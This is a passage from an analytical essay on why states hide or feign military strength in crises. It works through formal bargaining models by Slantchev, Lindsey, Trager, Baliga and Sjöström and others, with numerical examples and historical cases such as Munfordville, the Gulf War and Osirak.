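The second implication is that private information is harder to overcome than the standard models suggest. In those models, a strong state wants to correct a rival's false optimism but has trouble doing so. In Slantchev's model, only the strong state could correct the rival, and it may choose not to.

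The deception also makes it harder for the strong state to learn from its rival. If the rival mobilises or makes a risky public commitment, this would normally be evidence that it is stronger than the state had thought. But a state that has spent months encouraging its rival to be overconfident will attribute the rival's boldness to that overconfidence. Both sides may then ignore signals that would otherwise have led one of them to back down. Slantchev doesn't include this exchange of signals in his formal model, so this argument is a plausible extension of the model rather than a result.

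### Are democracies at a disadvantage?

The third implication is that openness can put democratic leaders at a disadvantage in a crisis. If a democratic leader can't hide the country's willingness to fight, that leader has to make the high demand when strong and the low demand when weak. Slantchev concludes that weak democratic leaders get worse terms than weak autocrats, and that strong ones have to run a greater risk of war to get the same terms as strong autocrats. This goes against the common view that open debate and the need to win elections keep democratic leaders from making threats they don't mean, so rivals take their threats seriously and concede more often. Slantchev replies that a rival that takes a threat seriously may also start preparing for war.

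His conclusion about weak leaders holds in the first example. A weak leader in a democracy gets 0.5 instead of 0.633, because strong leaders there don't pretend to be weak.

Slantchev's conclusion about strong leaders does not hold. If strong leaders can't feign weakness, the rival has to refuse about 55% of high demands to keep weak leaders from copying strong ones, slightly less than the 56% it refuses when strong leaders can feign weakness. Slantchev gets the opposite result because he assumes that a strong leader is indifferent between the two demands, but a strong leader who can't feign weakness doesn't have to be. War still becomes more common overall, rising from 14% to 27%, because every strong leader now makes the risky demand.

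The argument also needs public debate to stop leaders from feigning weakness, but the debate must not prove that they are strong. If it did, the rival would accept the demand of 0.8. *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* (Lindsey 2015) makes the general point that strong states in Slantchev's model would have no reason to feign weakness if they could prove their strength without losing anything.

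The argument also doesn't fully match the model, because public debate mostly reveals a country's resolve, while the secret in the model is its capability. Slantchev connects the two by counting a country as weak if it has a good army that it is unwilling to commit. That is reasonable if low resolve means sending fewer troops. But if a country would still fight with everything it had and only minds the losses more, learning this doesn't change its rival's reasons for arming.

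### Sandbagging in auctions and contests

Economists have found similar behaviour outside war. Hörner and Sahuguet (2007), in *Costly Signalling in Auctions*, studied a two-round auction in which bidders lose some of what they bid even if they don't win. The first bidder opens with a low or a high bid. The second bidder has to match a high bid or drop out. If both are still in, they submit sealed bids in the second round.

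A high opening bid may scare off the second bidder, but if it doesn't, the second bidder will expect strong competition and bid aggressively. A low opening bid won't scare off the second bidder, but it may lead them to bid less in the next round. Bidders who place a low value on the item open low. Those who value it moderately bluff by opening high and drop out if the other bidder matches them. Those who value it highly vary their opening bids, sometimes bidding low to win more cheaply later.

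Bluffing and feigned weakness therefore occur in the same equilibrium, whereas in Slantchev's simple model, which has only two types, they occur in separate equilibria. A state of middling strength could have reason to bluff in a crisis where a very strong state would have reason to hide its strength. Hörner and Sahuguet note that this resembles Baliga and Sjöström's model of arms races, in which weak types and very tough types both send a peaceful message and the types in between send a hostile one.

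They also explain that poker is a poor guide to this problem, because a player with a strong hand wants the opponent to bet more, while a strong bidder or state wants its opponent to put in less.

The same incentives appear when competitors meet more than once. In Münster's *Repeated Contests with Asymmetric Information* (2009), able contestants sometimes put in little effort early so that their opponents will underestimate them later. Contestants then put in less total effort and do better on average than in two unrelated contests, but the prize sometimes goes to someone who values it less. Kubitz's *Two-Stage Contests with Private Information* (2023) likewise finds that low-ability contestants prefer to appear strong and high-ability ones prefer to appear weak.

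Whether a strong state benefits from appearing weak also depends on how strong its opponent is. Catepillán, Figueroa and Lemus (2025), in *Signaling in dynamic contests with heterogeneous rivals*, analysed contests in which the side that puts in more effort wins and neither side recovers its effort. A strong contestant gains from appearing weak if its opponent is also strong, because a strong opponent who expects an easy win will relax. The prospect of facing a strong contestant would discourage a weak opponent, so appearing weak would not help. Slantchev's fuller model needs a similar condition, which is that the rival can exert effort fairly easily and so responds to a strong state by fighting harder.

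Catepillán and colleagues also found a drawback of feigning weakness that Slantchev, who considers a single crisis, leaves out. Suppose a challenger faces one opponent now and a strong one later. A strong challenger may hold back in the first contest to mislead the second opponent. The first opponent then has a better chance of winning and tries harder. If the first opponent is weak, the challenger loses more in the first contest than it gains in the second, and it would do better to face both at once. This suggests that a state with several rivals may be worse off for looking weak to one of them when another takes advantage.

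People in a laboratory also understate their ability when they benefit from doing so. Charness, Rustichini and van de Ven (2013), in *Self-Confidence and Strategic Behavior*, gave participants an intelligence test and asked how confident they were that they had scored in the top half. In some sessions, a second participant saw the answer and then chose whether to compete against the first on their test scores. When participants would gain from the other person staying out, men overstated their confidence and women did not. When they would gain from the other person competing, both men and women understated it. The answers strongly affected the second participants, who usually competed if their own stated confidence was higher than the first participant's and rarely did if it was lower.

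The experiment shows that people can see the advantage of looking weak and that others believe them when they do. But the participants faced an easier problem than a state does, because a strong state that looks weak in a crisis gives up better terms. Participants who understated their confidence lost something too, since the experiment rewarded honest answers, but they wanted a contest and had no better deal to lose.

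## Would states hide their strength even if they could prove it?

In September 1862, during the American Civil War, about 1,200 Union soldiers were guarding a railway bridge at Munfordville, Kentucky. Confederate cavalry demanded their surrender, but the garrison refused and repelled an attack the next morning. Two days later General Braxton Bragg arrived with about 24,000 men, and the Confederates told the Union commander, Colonel John Wilder, that he was surrounded. Wilder, who had heard such claims before, answered that if it was true, they had no reason to stop him from looking for himself. General Simon Buckner took him along the lines, Wilder counted the guns, and the garrison surrendered.

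Lindsey relies partly on Wilder's 1908 memoir, but his official 1862 report, which appears in *Morgan's First Kentucky Raid, Perryville Campaign Part I*, supports the story. Wilder wrote in the report that his officers had decided to resist unless they had "full evidence" of the enemy's strength, and that he counted forty-five cannon. A newspaper story reproduced by the history site Western Theater Civil War put the number at seventy-two. Wilder also had other reasons to give up, since his men were exhausted and short of ammunition and no help was coming.

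Proving strength can therefore be easy. Lindsey gives other examples, such as Bismarck showing the Russian ambassador his secret treaty with Austria in 1887 to get better terms from Russia. If proof were always this easy, strong states would provide it.

Lindsey objects to Slantchev's model of feigned weakness on this basis. In the model's first example, a strong state that could prove its strength at no cost would get 0.8 instead of an average of 0.633, so it would not feign weakness and there would be no war. Lindsey concedes that the rival might accept for the moment, then arm and demand new terms. But war would then happen because the rival cannot commit to a deal, not because the strong state has a secret.

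States often withhold proof of their strength because a rival could learn from it how to defend itself. Buckner lost little by showing Wilder his guns, because Wilder's surrounded garrison could do almost nothing with the information.

### A secret plan of attack

In Lindsey's model, both sides know how large the armies are and how much a war would cost, but only the attacker knows which plan of attack would work. It can attack by a route whose prospects both sides understand, or by one whose prospects only it knows. The rival has to choose which route to guard. The "route" doesn't have to be a place, and the secret could be a new technology that makes an unlikely plan possible.

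In this example, a rival that guards the route the attacker takes halves the attacker's chance of winning. A weak state has no good alternative to the known route, while a strong state has one so good that it would attack that way even if the rival were guarding it.

| Attacker's chance of winning | Rival guards the known route | Rival guards the other route |
|---|---|---|
| Weak state, using the known route | 0.2 | 0.4 |
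| Strong state, using the other route | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The rival first makes an offer. The state can accept it, go to war, or prove whether it is weak or strong. Lindsey assumes that the proof is fully convincing and that the two sides then make a deal, splitting equally what they save by not fighting. If war costs each side 0.1, a state that proves it is weak gets 0.2 and one that proves it is strong gets 0.4.

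Now suppose the rival does not know which type it faces and guards each route half the time. A strong state would win with probability 0.6, so its war payoff is 0.5, and it would rather fight than reveal its strength. A weak state would win with probability 0.3, so its war payoff is 0.2, the same as it would get by revealing its weakness. Proving its type would not in itself reduce either state's payoff, but the state would lose the chance of catching its rival guarding the wrong route.

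The rival is willing to guard either route only if one in three of the states it fights is strong. Suppose 5 of 100 states are strong and 95 are weak. Then all 5 strong states and 10 of the weak ones go to war, while the other 85 reveal their weakness and settle.

The rival could prevent all 15 of these wars by offering slightly more than 0.25 at the start. A weak state would refuse that offer only if the rival were guarding the wrong route more than three-quarters of the time. But a strong state would rather reveal its strength than fight a rival that guarded against it so often. If no strong state fought, the rival would know that any state going to war was weak, so a weak state could not surprise it.

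The rival does not make this offer because it would have to give more than 0.25 to every weak state, when most will settle for 0.2. Its average payoff is 0.755 without the offer and about 0.743 with it. If more than about one state in fifteen were strong, the rival would make the offer and there would be no war. In Lindsey's model, a state that wants to be certain of peace only has to offer enough to satisfy its weakest possible opponent, whereas in most models it has to satisfy the strongest.

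War also disappears from this example if it costs each side more than about 0.13, because strong states then prefer to reveal their strength. Lindsey finds that war is most likely when the value of surprise is neither very low nor very high. States have no reason to keep their secrets if surprise is worth very little, and if it is worth a great deal, the rival is frightened enough to make the generous offer.

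### War from overestimating a rival

Lindsey shows that war can result from overestimating a rival as well as from optimism. Blainey and many later theorists blamed wars on optimism, and in the standard models, a state that overestimates its rival just concedes more than it has to.

In his model's example, weak states start two-thirds of the wars. The rival thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the state it faces is strong, so half the time it guards against an attack that a weak state could not usefully make. If it knew the state was weak, it would guard the known route, and the weak state would do better to settle. A weak state therefore has a reason to look strong even if its rival will never concede anything, because a rival that fears the wrong attack will misplace its forces.

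A state's willingness to fight is also weaker evidence of its strength than other theorists have supposed. In the standard models, only strong states fight, so a rival that sees a state preparing for war should reconsider. In this example, the state's decision to fight raises the rival's belief that it is strong from 5% to 33%, so the rival still thinks the state is twice as likely to be weak as strong.

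A state that settles may even be stronger than one that fights. Lindsey includes a middle type whose two routes are equally good. Because a rival cannot guard both, this state has a 0.3 chance of winning even when the rival knows its type. It settles because it gets 0.3 by revealing its type and would get only 0.2 by fighting.

The model leaves out the possibility that a state could prove its strength without giving away its plan. It also treats the proof as completely convincing, which few real demonstrations are. But the kind of secret it describes is common. Lindsey cites Barton Whaley's survey of 63 attempted surprise attacks between 1914 and 1968. In nearly three-quarters of them, the attacker surprised the defender about the place or direction of the attack.

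### The Gulf War and Minorca

Lindsey's case of underestimation is the Gulf War. The United Nations had given Iraq until 15 January 1991 to leave Kuwait. Iraqi commanders expected the Americans to attack straight into Kuwait. They did not think they could defeat the assault, but they hoped to inflict several thousand casualties and then negotiate. American planners similarly expected 2,000 dead and 8,000 wounded on that route, and their commander, General Norman Schwarzkopf, had been given guidance that 10,000 casualties would be unacceptable. The planners chose instead to go around the Iraqi army through the desert to the west, in the "left hook", and expected 3,000 to 5,000 casualties.

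The United States could have shown Iraq that the left hook through the desert would work. The plan depended on satellite navigation, and more than 80% of the receivers that American forces used were commercial models that Iraqi agents could have bought. Iraq could also have sent a few vehicles into the desert to check that armour could cross it. But if Iraq had expected the attack, it could have moved its best troops to meet it. Lindsey does not count hiding the plan as feigned weakness, because the Americans did not try to hide the size of their army.

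The case fits the model, but Lindsey infers the American motive from the military logic and cites no record of leaders weighing surprise against a better deal. Iraq might have refused to leave even if it had known the plan. The political scientist John Mueller argued that Iraqi commanders should have had access to the facts about the terrain and the navigation system, so poor analysis may explain their mistake as much as American secrecy does.

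More direct evidence of this reasoning comes from 1945, when American officials considered demonstrating the atomic bomb to Japan before using it. They decided against it partly because Japan might respond by moving prisoners of war near likely targets or concentrating its fighters on intercepting the bombers. The two countries were already at war, however, so this decision does not show that a state would start a war to keep such a secret.

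Lindsey's example of a war caused by overestimation is the Seven Years' War. In early 1756, Britain knew that the French had a force at Toulon that could take the island of Minorca unless Britain reinforced it. But British leaders also believed that France was about to invade England. Intelligence reports described a vast number of flat-bottomed boats, but the French had no troop transports in the Channel ports. By January, France had dropped any plan to invade, though it kept pretending to prepare. Britain brought in 8,000 Hessian troops to defend the English coast and kept an unnecessarily strong fleet in the Channel. It was late to send ships to the Mediterranean, and sent only a small squadron. The French invaded and took Minorca, and Britain declared war when it heard of the invasion.

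This is good evidence that exaggerated fears can lead a state to defend the wrong place, but weaker evidence that such fears caused the war. Lindsey argues that a stronger British force in the Mediterranean might have prevented the wider war, but British and French forces were already fighting in North America, and the two countries had other reasons to fight.

### Which secrets are worth revealing in peacetime

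Green and Long studied what they call clandestine capabilities, which a state may lose by revealing them. A new tank still works after an enemy learns about it. But if a state can disable enemy missiles through a flaw in their software, that method may become useless once the enemy finds and repairs the flaw. Yet a state cannot use such a capability to deter a rival that doesn't know about it.

They argue that a state should consider both how easily its rival could counter such a capability and whether it has other ways of doing the same job. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long 2017) gives an example at each extreme. According to East German intelligence, in the early 1980s the United States developed a programme called Canopy Wing to interfere with the Soviet command system, including control of nuclear forces. The United States had strong reasons to keep the programme secret,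 because it promised a great advantage in war and the Soviets could probably have repaired the weaknesses it exploited fairly easily. But in 1983, after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration revealed that it had intercepted Soviet air defence communications, to show that Moscow was lying about the incident. The Americans had other sources of intelligence, and the Soviets would have found it expensive to change their procedures and encryption.

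Green and Long's main case is the American effort to track Soviet submarines that carried nuclear missiles, which Long described in the International Security podcast episode *Concealing and revealing clandestine military capabilities* (2021). In the 1960s, tracking gave the United States warning of Soviet preparations for a major war that it could hardly get any other way. American officials thought the Soviets could counter it easily, so they kept it secret until a spy ring led by John Walker, who worked in the US Navy, revealed it. The Soviets then built missiles with a longer range and kept their submarines closer to home, where they could protect them.

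By the 1980s, the United States had recovered some of this ability, and its admirals began to discuss it openly, including before Congress. They had become confident that the Soviet Union would struggle to build quiet submarines even if it knew why it needed them. A former policymaker told Green and Long that the aim was to show the Soviets a mountain too high to climb.

The change from secrecy to openness fits the theory, but the evidence that openness worked is less clear. Cote's *The Third Battle* titles its chapter on 1980 to 1990 "ASW and Acoustic Parity" (ASW is anti-submarine warfare), which suggests that Soviet submarines became as quiet as American ones sooner than the Americans had expected. It is also hard to tell how much the Soviets changed in response to what they learned. *Article Review 145* (Holmes 2020) attributes their move to home waters partly to improving Western methods,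 but also to a longstanding preference for defence, which better missiles let them act on.

A state may be able to partly avoid choosing between revealing and hiding its strength by showing what a weapon can do but not how it works. An AI company might similarly announce a new capability and withhold the method. Green and Long think the United States did this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, letting the Soviets learn that the technology was real while feeding them false technical details. In 1988 the CIA reported that it had no evidence of a Soviet system to counter stealth. Some of this account comes from a person who helped design the deception campaign and had reason to present it as a success.

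This works only if the rival can see the effect, since it may treat an announcement alone as a bluff. Appearances can also mislead in the other direction. Holmes points out that Soviet warships, with their missiles and guns on deck, looked more formidable than American ships, which had better weapons stored out of sight.

### Revealing a weapon in a crisis

Long is doubtful about revealing secrets in a crisis. Suppose a state reveals a secret weapon during a territorial dispute and its rival backs down. Unless the state settles the dispute then, the rival can correct its weaknesses and return in two years, and the state will have used up its secret and gained only a delay. Long thinks peacetime offers better opportunities because a state can use what it reveals to influence which forces its rival builds.

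Jensen and colleagues (2024), in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, see more value in revealing weapons during a crisis. Their study, for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, uses a formal model of an aggressor and a defender in a long rivalry. They chose a model over historical cases because most states conceal or exaggerate their power, which makes the record unreliable. They conclude that a state has reason to reveal a secret weapon in three situations:

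- It is much stronger than its rival, but the rival doesn't realise this. Revealing the weapon can take the place of a more dangerous show of force.
- The two sides are about equally strong, but the rival's leaders are taking reckless risks, perhaps because they think they are losing ground. Seeing the weapon may make them reconsider.
- Its forces have done badly in another war, and rivals have lowered their estimate of its power. The authors expect Russia to display new weapons for this reason after its losses in Ukraine.

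Conversely, a state has less reason to reveal its secrets if its rival looks weak. The authors suggest that if China judged American power by how easily Russia had jammed Western missiles in Ukraine, it would see little need to reveal its own new weapons in a crisis over Taiwan. If it judged that power by America's success in shooting down Houthi missiles, it would have more reason to reveal them.

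The study describes its model in words without giving the payoffs or proofs, so readers can't check how far the conclusions depend on its assumptions. Its Taiwan and South China Sea examples are hypothetical, so they illustrate the argument but don't test it. The study acknowledges that revealing a weapon may cause escalation or give the rival time to develop countermeasures, but it doesn't show when the benefit would outweigh these risks.

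The advice also depends on the rival believing what it sees. A state whose forces have just done badly would find it hardest to be believed, because it would want to display an impressive new weapon whether or not the weapon worked. Its rival would need evidence that the weapon worked, such as a test it could observe, but the more the test revealed, the more it would help the rival prepare a defence.

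## When does looking strong provoke a rival instead of deterring it?

A state that convinces a rival of its strength can still end up worse off, because the rival may not back down. In Vienna in June 1961, the American president John F. Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev each threatened war over Berlin, and neither gave way. Khrushchev approved most of a KGB plan to stir up trouble elsewhere to tie down American resources. Kennedy began to take the idea of a nuclear first strike more seriously.

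Most models of crisis bargaining allow a threatened state only to concede or stand firm. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, points out that it can also build arms, look for new allies, drain the other side's resources or attack first. In Slantchev's model of feigned weakness, the rival arms only once talks have failed and war is certain, but in Trager's it can prepare while peace is still possible, so a threat may cause a war that would not otherwise have happened.

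In Trager's model, each side knows the other's chance of winning a war but not the other's resolve, which depends on what the war would cost it. A state that hides its strength in this model is therefore pretending to be unwilling to fight rather than to have a weak army.

### How a costless threat can be informative

The game has three stages. First, a state either threatens its rival or stays silent, and neither choice directly affects its payoff. The rival then decides whether to take a disputed step, such as occupying territory, and whether to prepare for war. Finally, each side decides whether to attack.

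In Trager's example, the state holds 0.6 of the prize, and the rival's step would reduce this to 0.4. The state's chance of winning a war is 0.5 against an unprepared rival and 0.3 against a prepared one. War costs the state between 0.015 and 0.615, with every value equally likely. (Trager gives the range as 0.15 to 0.75, but his results follow from the lower range.) War would cost an unprepared rival at least 0.6. Preparing costs the rival 0.2, but war then costs it only a further 0.015 to 0.265.

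Only states with war costs below 0.1 would fight an unprepared rival over the step, and they make up 14% of states, while 34% of rivals would rather prepare and fight than give up the step.

- If the state says nothing, the rival takes the step without preparing, and a state that is unwilling to fight gets 0.4.
- If the state makes a threat, 66% of rivals back down and it keeps 0.6. The other 34% prepare and attack, and it gets 0.3 minus its war costs.
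- A state with war costs of 0.2 averages 0.43 by threatening, so it makes the threat. A state with war costs of 0.5 would average 0.33, so it stays silent.

The 46% of states with war costs below about 0.29 make threats, and the rest stay silent. Every state that would really fight is among those that threaten, so a threat raises the rival's belief that the state would fight from 14% to 31%, while silence lowers it to zero. More than two-thirds of the threats are bluffs, but most rivals still back down because being caught unprepared would be too damaging.

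Talk can be informative here because not every state wants to seem willing to fight. A state that war would hurt badly would like the concession, but it is more afraid of provoking an attack.

In Trager's model, threats carry information only if the rival benefits from preparing and is neither too likely nor too unlikely to back down. If it almost always backs down, every state will threaten it, so threats will reveal nothing. Trager also assumes that the disputed step has a fixed size. If a prepared rival could take more without fighting, it would have no need to attack, and bluffing would again be safe. The model always has another equilibrium in which the rival ignores whatever the state says.

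Trager reports that talk makes war less likely. Without it, the rival always takes the step and the risk of war is 14%. He puts the risk with talk at 4% when rivals are slightly less resolved. But in the example above, 46% of states make threats and 34% of the rivals they threaten attack, so the risk is between 15% and 16%. His lower figure seems to leave out the wars that prepared rivals start against bluffers. The model is better evidence that private threats can be informative than that they make war less likely.

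### Why a resolved state may give no warning

Suppose the rival is more likely to be resolved, so that 49% of rivals would fight if threatened. A highly resolved state, with war costs of only 0.015, can either threaten or stay silent, let the rival take the step unprepared, and then attack.

| Rivals that would fight if threatened | State's average payoff from a threat | State's payoff from a surprise attack |
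|---|---|---|
| 34% | 0.493 | 0.485 |
| 49% | 0.447 | 0.485 |

In the second case the state prefers surprise. Out of 100 possible states, the 12 most resolved attack without warning, two make threats they would carry out, two bluff, and the remaining 84 stay silent and don't fight. A threat now raises the rival's belief that the state would fight from 14% to 49%. Silence lowers it only to 13%, because the most resolved states are also silent.

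About half of the surprise attacks hit rivals that would have backed down if the state had warned them. Trager calls these "diplomatically avoidable wars". The state could have made a verbal threat that its rival would take seriously, which the resolved state in Fearon's account cannot do. It attacks without warning because it does not know which rivals would back down and prefers not to alert the others.

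Trager illustrates this with Israel's bombing of the Osirak nuclear reactor in Iraq in 1981. If Israel had demanded that Iraq stop building the reactor, Iraq would most likely have mobilised its air defences. This reading is plausible, but Trager cites no record of Israeli leaders weighing whether to warn Iraq or attack by surprise.

### Bismarck's answer to Russia in 1876

In autumn 1876, Russia asked Germany what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany replied that it could not guarantee its neutrality and that a lasting weakening of Austria would be against German interests. Germany gave this answer privately, so it risked no embarrassment at home, and worded it too vaguely to stake much of its reputation on it.

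The German chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, nevertheless thought the reply had created a "new situation". The Tsar had expected a promise of neutrality and was openly upset for days. According to the Russian diplomat Kartsov, Russia gave up on declaring war on Austria because Bismarck had warned that Germany would not allow Austria's destruction.

Trager argues that the Russians believed Germany's warning because a Germany that cared little about Austria would not have risked giving it. An offended Russia might have allied with France, which had been hostile to Germany since losing a war to it six years before. Bismarck wrote in a circular that even a tacit threat could push the Tsar into alliances that would harm both Germany and Russia.

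The case is good evidence that a private statement can change a rival's expectations and that leaders worry about provoking the rival, but weaker evidence that this worry made the statement believable. According to Kartsov, Bismarck also explained that Germany needed Austria for the balance of power, and the Russians could judge that argument for themselves. The feared reaction also did not come at the time. Russia allied with France about fifteen years later, after several other quarrels with Germany.

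Trager later looked for the same pattern in British diplomatic documents from 1855 to 1914. In *Roundtable XI-16* (Maddux, Hall and colleagues, 2020), a discussion of the resulting book, Anne Sartori reports that British officials learned more from the threats of weaker adversaries. Trager's theory predicts this because weaker states risk more by making threats. Officials also drew many more conclusions from diplomacy than from military facts such as arms building. Sartori cautions that Foreign Office staff may have written more about diplomacy simply because it was their job.

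Another contributor, Brian Rathbun, doubts that the behavior the theory describes is as rational as it looks. China would harm itself if it responded to American tariffs by ending cooperation over North Korea, and he thinks states punish each other in this way out of anger. Trager replies that a state facing a demand it can't accept has sound reasons to find a protector or even strike first, whatever its leaders feel. This is convincing when the demand threatens a state's security, but less so in a trade dispute. Whatever the motive for retaliation, a state that expects it has reason to be careful about looking threatening.

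### Neither confirming nor denying

A state can also leave its rival unsure what weapons it has. Israel does this with its nuclear weapons, possibly to deter attack without inviting sanctions or an arms race. A North Korean official once told visiting American scientists that the United States might act against his country if they reported that it had the bomb. A state that lacks such weapons can use the same doubt to discourage attack, as Iraq may have done in the late 1990s.

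*Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models both uses together. A small power decides whether to start a secret weapons programme, which may fail, and whether to admit inspectors, who never make mistakes. A big power then decides whether to attack. Its leader may be a dove, who normally doesn't want war; a hawk, who always attacks; or an opportunist, who attacks only if the small power is unarmed. A few small powers are of a dangerous type that might pass weapons to terrorists, and inspectors can't detect which ones are.

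This example of their model uses invented numbers. Half of the leaders are doves, 30% are opportunists and 20% are hawks. The programme costs 0.18 and works half the time. An attack costs the small power 1 if it is unarmed and 0.1 if it is armed. One small power in ten is dangerous and always tries to arm. (An attack is worth between −0.5 and 0.5 to the leader, with every value equally likely, and 0.6 less if the target is armed. Leaving weapons in place costs the leader 0.2 if the small power is ordinary and 1.2 if it is dangerous.)

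| | Full disclosure | Full ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary small powers that try to arm | 100% | 72% |
| Small powers that end up armed | 50% | 38% |
| Chance of attack on an armed small power | 20% | 40% |
| Chance of attack on an unarmed small power | 50% | 40% |
| Overall chance of attack | 35% | 40% |

With full disclosure, a small power can't hide from opportunists that it is unarmed, so it tries to arm. Ambiguity gives it some protection even without weapons, so it is less likely to start a weapons programme. But some opportunists then attack armed states by mistake, so in this example ambiguity leads to fewer weapons but more attacks.

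In the equilibrium with full ambiguity, an armed state does not try to deter the opportunists by showing its weapons. If it did, the big power would take it to be dangerous, and in this example even doves would then attack. Baliga and Sjöström defend the big power's inference by arguing that a dangerous state has more to gain from being left in peace with its weapons, so it has more reason to try to prevent an attack by showing them.

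Hawks and doves prefer ambiguity, because inspections wouldn't change what they do and fewer states arm under ambiguity. Some opportunists prefer disclosure. One who would gain 0.1 by attacking an unarmed state averages −0.10 with disclosure and −0.125 with ambiguity. The small power does slightly better with ambiguity in this example, averaging −0.40 instead of −0.44, but it could do worse if more opportunists attacked by mistake.

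These results depend on the cost of the programme. If it cost less than about 0.16, every small power would try to arm even under ambiguity, so ambiguity would not reduce the spread of weapons. If it cost more than 0.20, ordinary small powers could be content to stay unarmed under full disclosure, and the usual case for inspections would hold.

The big power can also speak first. In a third equilibrium, some opportunists send a tough message, which amounts to demanding inspections, while hawks and doves send a conciliatory one. In the example, only about 7% of leaders send the tough message. The small power then always arms and reveals any weapons it gets. Its programme fails half the time, and when it does, the big power attacks. After a conciliatory message, 68% of ordinary small powers try to arm, and the chance of attack is 40%. The conciliatory message reassures the small power only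 if hawks are rare enough compared with doves. Otherwise, the small power will suspect a trap and arm anyway.

### Coercion rewards looking strong and reassurance rewards looking harmless

Debs and Monteiro (2014) show in *Known Unknowns* that adversaries who suspect a state of secretly building up its military power may strike preventively, even without conclusive evidence. A growing power therefore has reason to look harmless before its rival has any proof. A government that feared sabotage of its AI programme would have a similar reason.

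*Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder 2026) distinguishes reassurance from the coercive bargaining in most crisis models. In coercion, a state wants its rival to think it cares enough about the dispute to fight unless it gets more, so a weakly resolved state exaggerates its willingness to fight. In reassurance, a state wants its rival to think their goals are compatible, so that the rival won't arm, form hostile alliances or try to stop it from growing. A hostile state therefore hides its aims.

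Yoder finds that states have reason to reassure a rival when three conditions hold. The rival must be unsure of the state's goals. The two sides' goals must not conflict so badly that the state would rather pursue its own at once. And the rival must be able to protect itself in ways that hurt the state. If the rival cannot hurt it, the state has no reason to look harmless and should press for the best terms it can get.

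He argues that reassurance is usually harder than coercion. A state that means to fight loses nothing by making a public threat that is hard to back down from. But a peaceful state that reduces its army to reassure one rival may leave itself exposed to another.

Growing power makes this worse. A state that threatens war while weak will be even more willing to fight when strong, so its growth makes the threat more believable. But a state that cooperates while weak may stop once it no longer has to. In the early 2000s, for example, China had done little to challenge the American-led order, but some American observers noted that a hostile China would have behaved the same way to avoid containment. The United States remained unsure of China's intentions and took precautions.

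Yoder writes about goals, but a state can also look harmless by hiding its capability. A rising state that can't prove it is friendly may find it easier to persuade its rival that it is not rising very fast. The rival would then put off asking what the state means to do with its power, although it may be more suspicious when it does ask.

### When a state has to do both

A threat needs to come with an assurance, since a rival that expects punishment whatever it does has no reason to comply. As *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* points out, greater power makes a state's threats more believable and its promises of restraint less so. For both to be believed, a powerful state needs a reputation for leaving alone those who comply.

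*Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining* (Kydd and McManus, 2017) finds that threats are useful in most disputes because they can win better terms, but that assurances are necessary only when war would follow without them. This can happen because power is shifting or because the sides place too little value on a compromise. When power is shifting, a rival may fear that each concession will make the next demand harder to resist. Even then, an assurance may be false, a possibility the paper discusses in the Sudetenland crisis of 1938.

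A state can sometimes separate the two tasks by issue. Yoder's example is the United States and China, which bargain over Taiwan while each tries to judge the other's broader aims. Such a state could say that it would fight over one territory and has no claims elsewhere. But its rival can't always tell whether an action, such as building new warships, is preparation for that limited dispute or the start of something larger.

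The problem is harder when audiences would react in opposite ways to the same information. Hummel (2015), in *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries*, considers a country with two possible enemies. One would attack if the country were weak, and the other would attack preemptively if the country were developing a strong military.

Suppose a country has two enemies, and both think there is a 50% chance that it is strong. The first will attack if it is more than 60% sure that the country is weak, and the second will attack if it is more than 60% sure that the country is strong. Neither will attack if the country reveals nothing, but one of them will if it reveals its true strength. Ambiguity is therefore the best policy whether the country is weak or strong.

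But if each enemy needed to be only 40% sure, ambiguity would provoke both. It would also fail if their spies could find out the truth. In Hummel's model, whether ambiguity can last depends on how hawkish the enemies are and how good their intelligence is.

An ally may be one of the audiences. The United States has long avoided saying whether it would defend Taiwan. In the model in *Strategic Ambiguity or Commitment*, this ambiguity deters China as if the United States would fight, while Taiwan invests in its own defence as if the United States would not. This result requires each government to prepare for the possibility that is worse for it. If both acted on the same estimate of the odds of American help, ambiguity would not have both effects.

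Voters also judge how leaders deal with rivals. Yoder notes that publics tend to punish concessions more than shows of strength. A leader who tries to look harmless to a rival may therefore look weak to voters, and a boast meant for voters may alarm the rival.

### If the rival discovers the concealment

Hiding strength can provoke a rival that discovers it. A rival that finds a hidden army or weapons programme learns that the state is stronger than it seemed and chose to hide it. The rival may conclude that the state was planning an attack, and respond more harshly than it would have to an open build-up.

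Whether hiding a programme is safer than showing it depends on the chance of discovery. Suppose an open programme has a 30% chance of provoking preventive action. A hidden one has a 60% chance if the rival discovers it in time, and a 10% chance if the rival only suspects it. Hiding is then safer as long as the chance of discovery is below 40%, even though discovery doubles the danger. Timing matters too, because the rival must discover the programme while it can still be stopped. A state that expects to be too strong to attack by the time it is found out has less to fear from discovery.

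Discovering a state's hidden weapons is also less alarming if most armed states hide theirs. Baliga and Sjöström's model has no spies, but one can be added to the example with full ambiguity. If a spy found that the small power was armed, the big power would think it only slightly more likely than before to be dangerous, because most armed states in that example are ordinary ones that refuse inspections. Only 23% of leaders would then attack, compared with 40% who attack without knowing whether the small power is armed. In that equilibrium, the big power is alarmed instead by a state that volunteers the information. A hidden arsenal would be much more suspicious in an equilibrium where every armed state is expected to disclose its weapons.

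The objection is stronger against concealment as a general practice. Trager observes that once rivals know resolved states may hide their intentions, peaceful signals become harder to believe. Debs and Monteiro find that peace prevails when military investments are perfectly transparent, because the threat of preventive war deters a large and rapid build-up. When investments can go undetected, rivals may attack a state with nothing to hide because they suspect it of arming. So a single state may gain by concealing its strength, even though states would be safer if none could hide theirs.

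## Does the wish to be believed later keep states from bluffing?

A government that makes an empty threat today may want a rival to believe a real one next year, but most of the models so far treat a dispute as if it were the last. The political scientist Anne Sartori built a theory of diplomacy on the concern with being believed later in *The Might of the Pen* (2002) and expanded it in *Deterrence by Diplomacy* (2005).

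### How a caught bluff weakens the next threat

In Sartori's model, a state faces an endless series of disputes, each over a different issue, and only the state knows how much it cares about each one. This value is new every time, so rivals can't infer from the state's behaviour over one issue how much it will care about the next. The state can threaten to fight, and making the threat does it no direct harm. But rivals know its recent record, and if it has failed to carry out a threat, they stop listening to it for a while.

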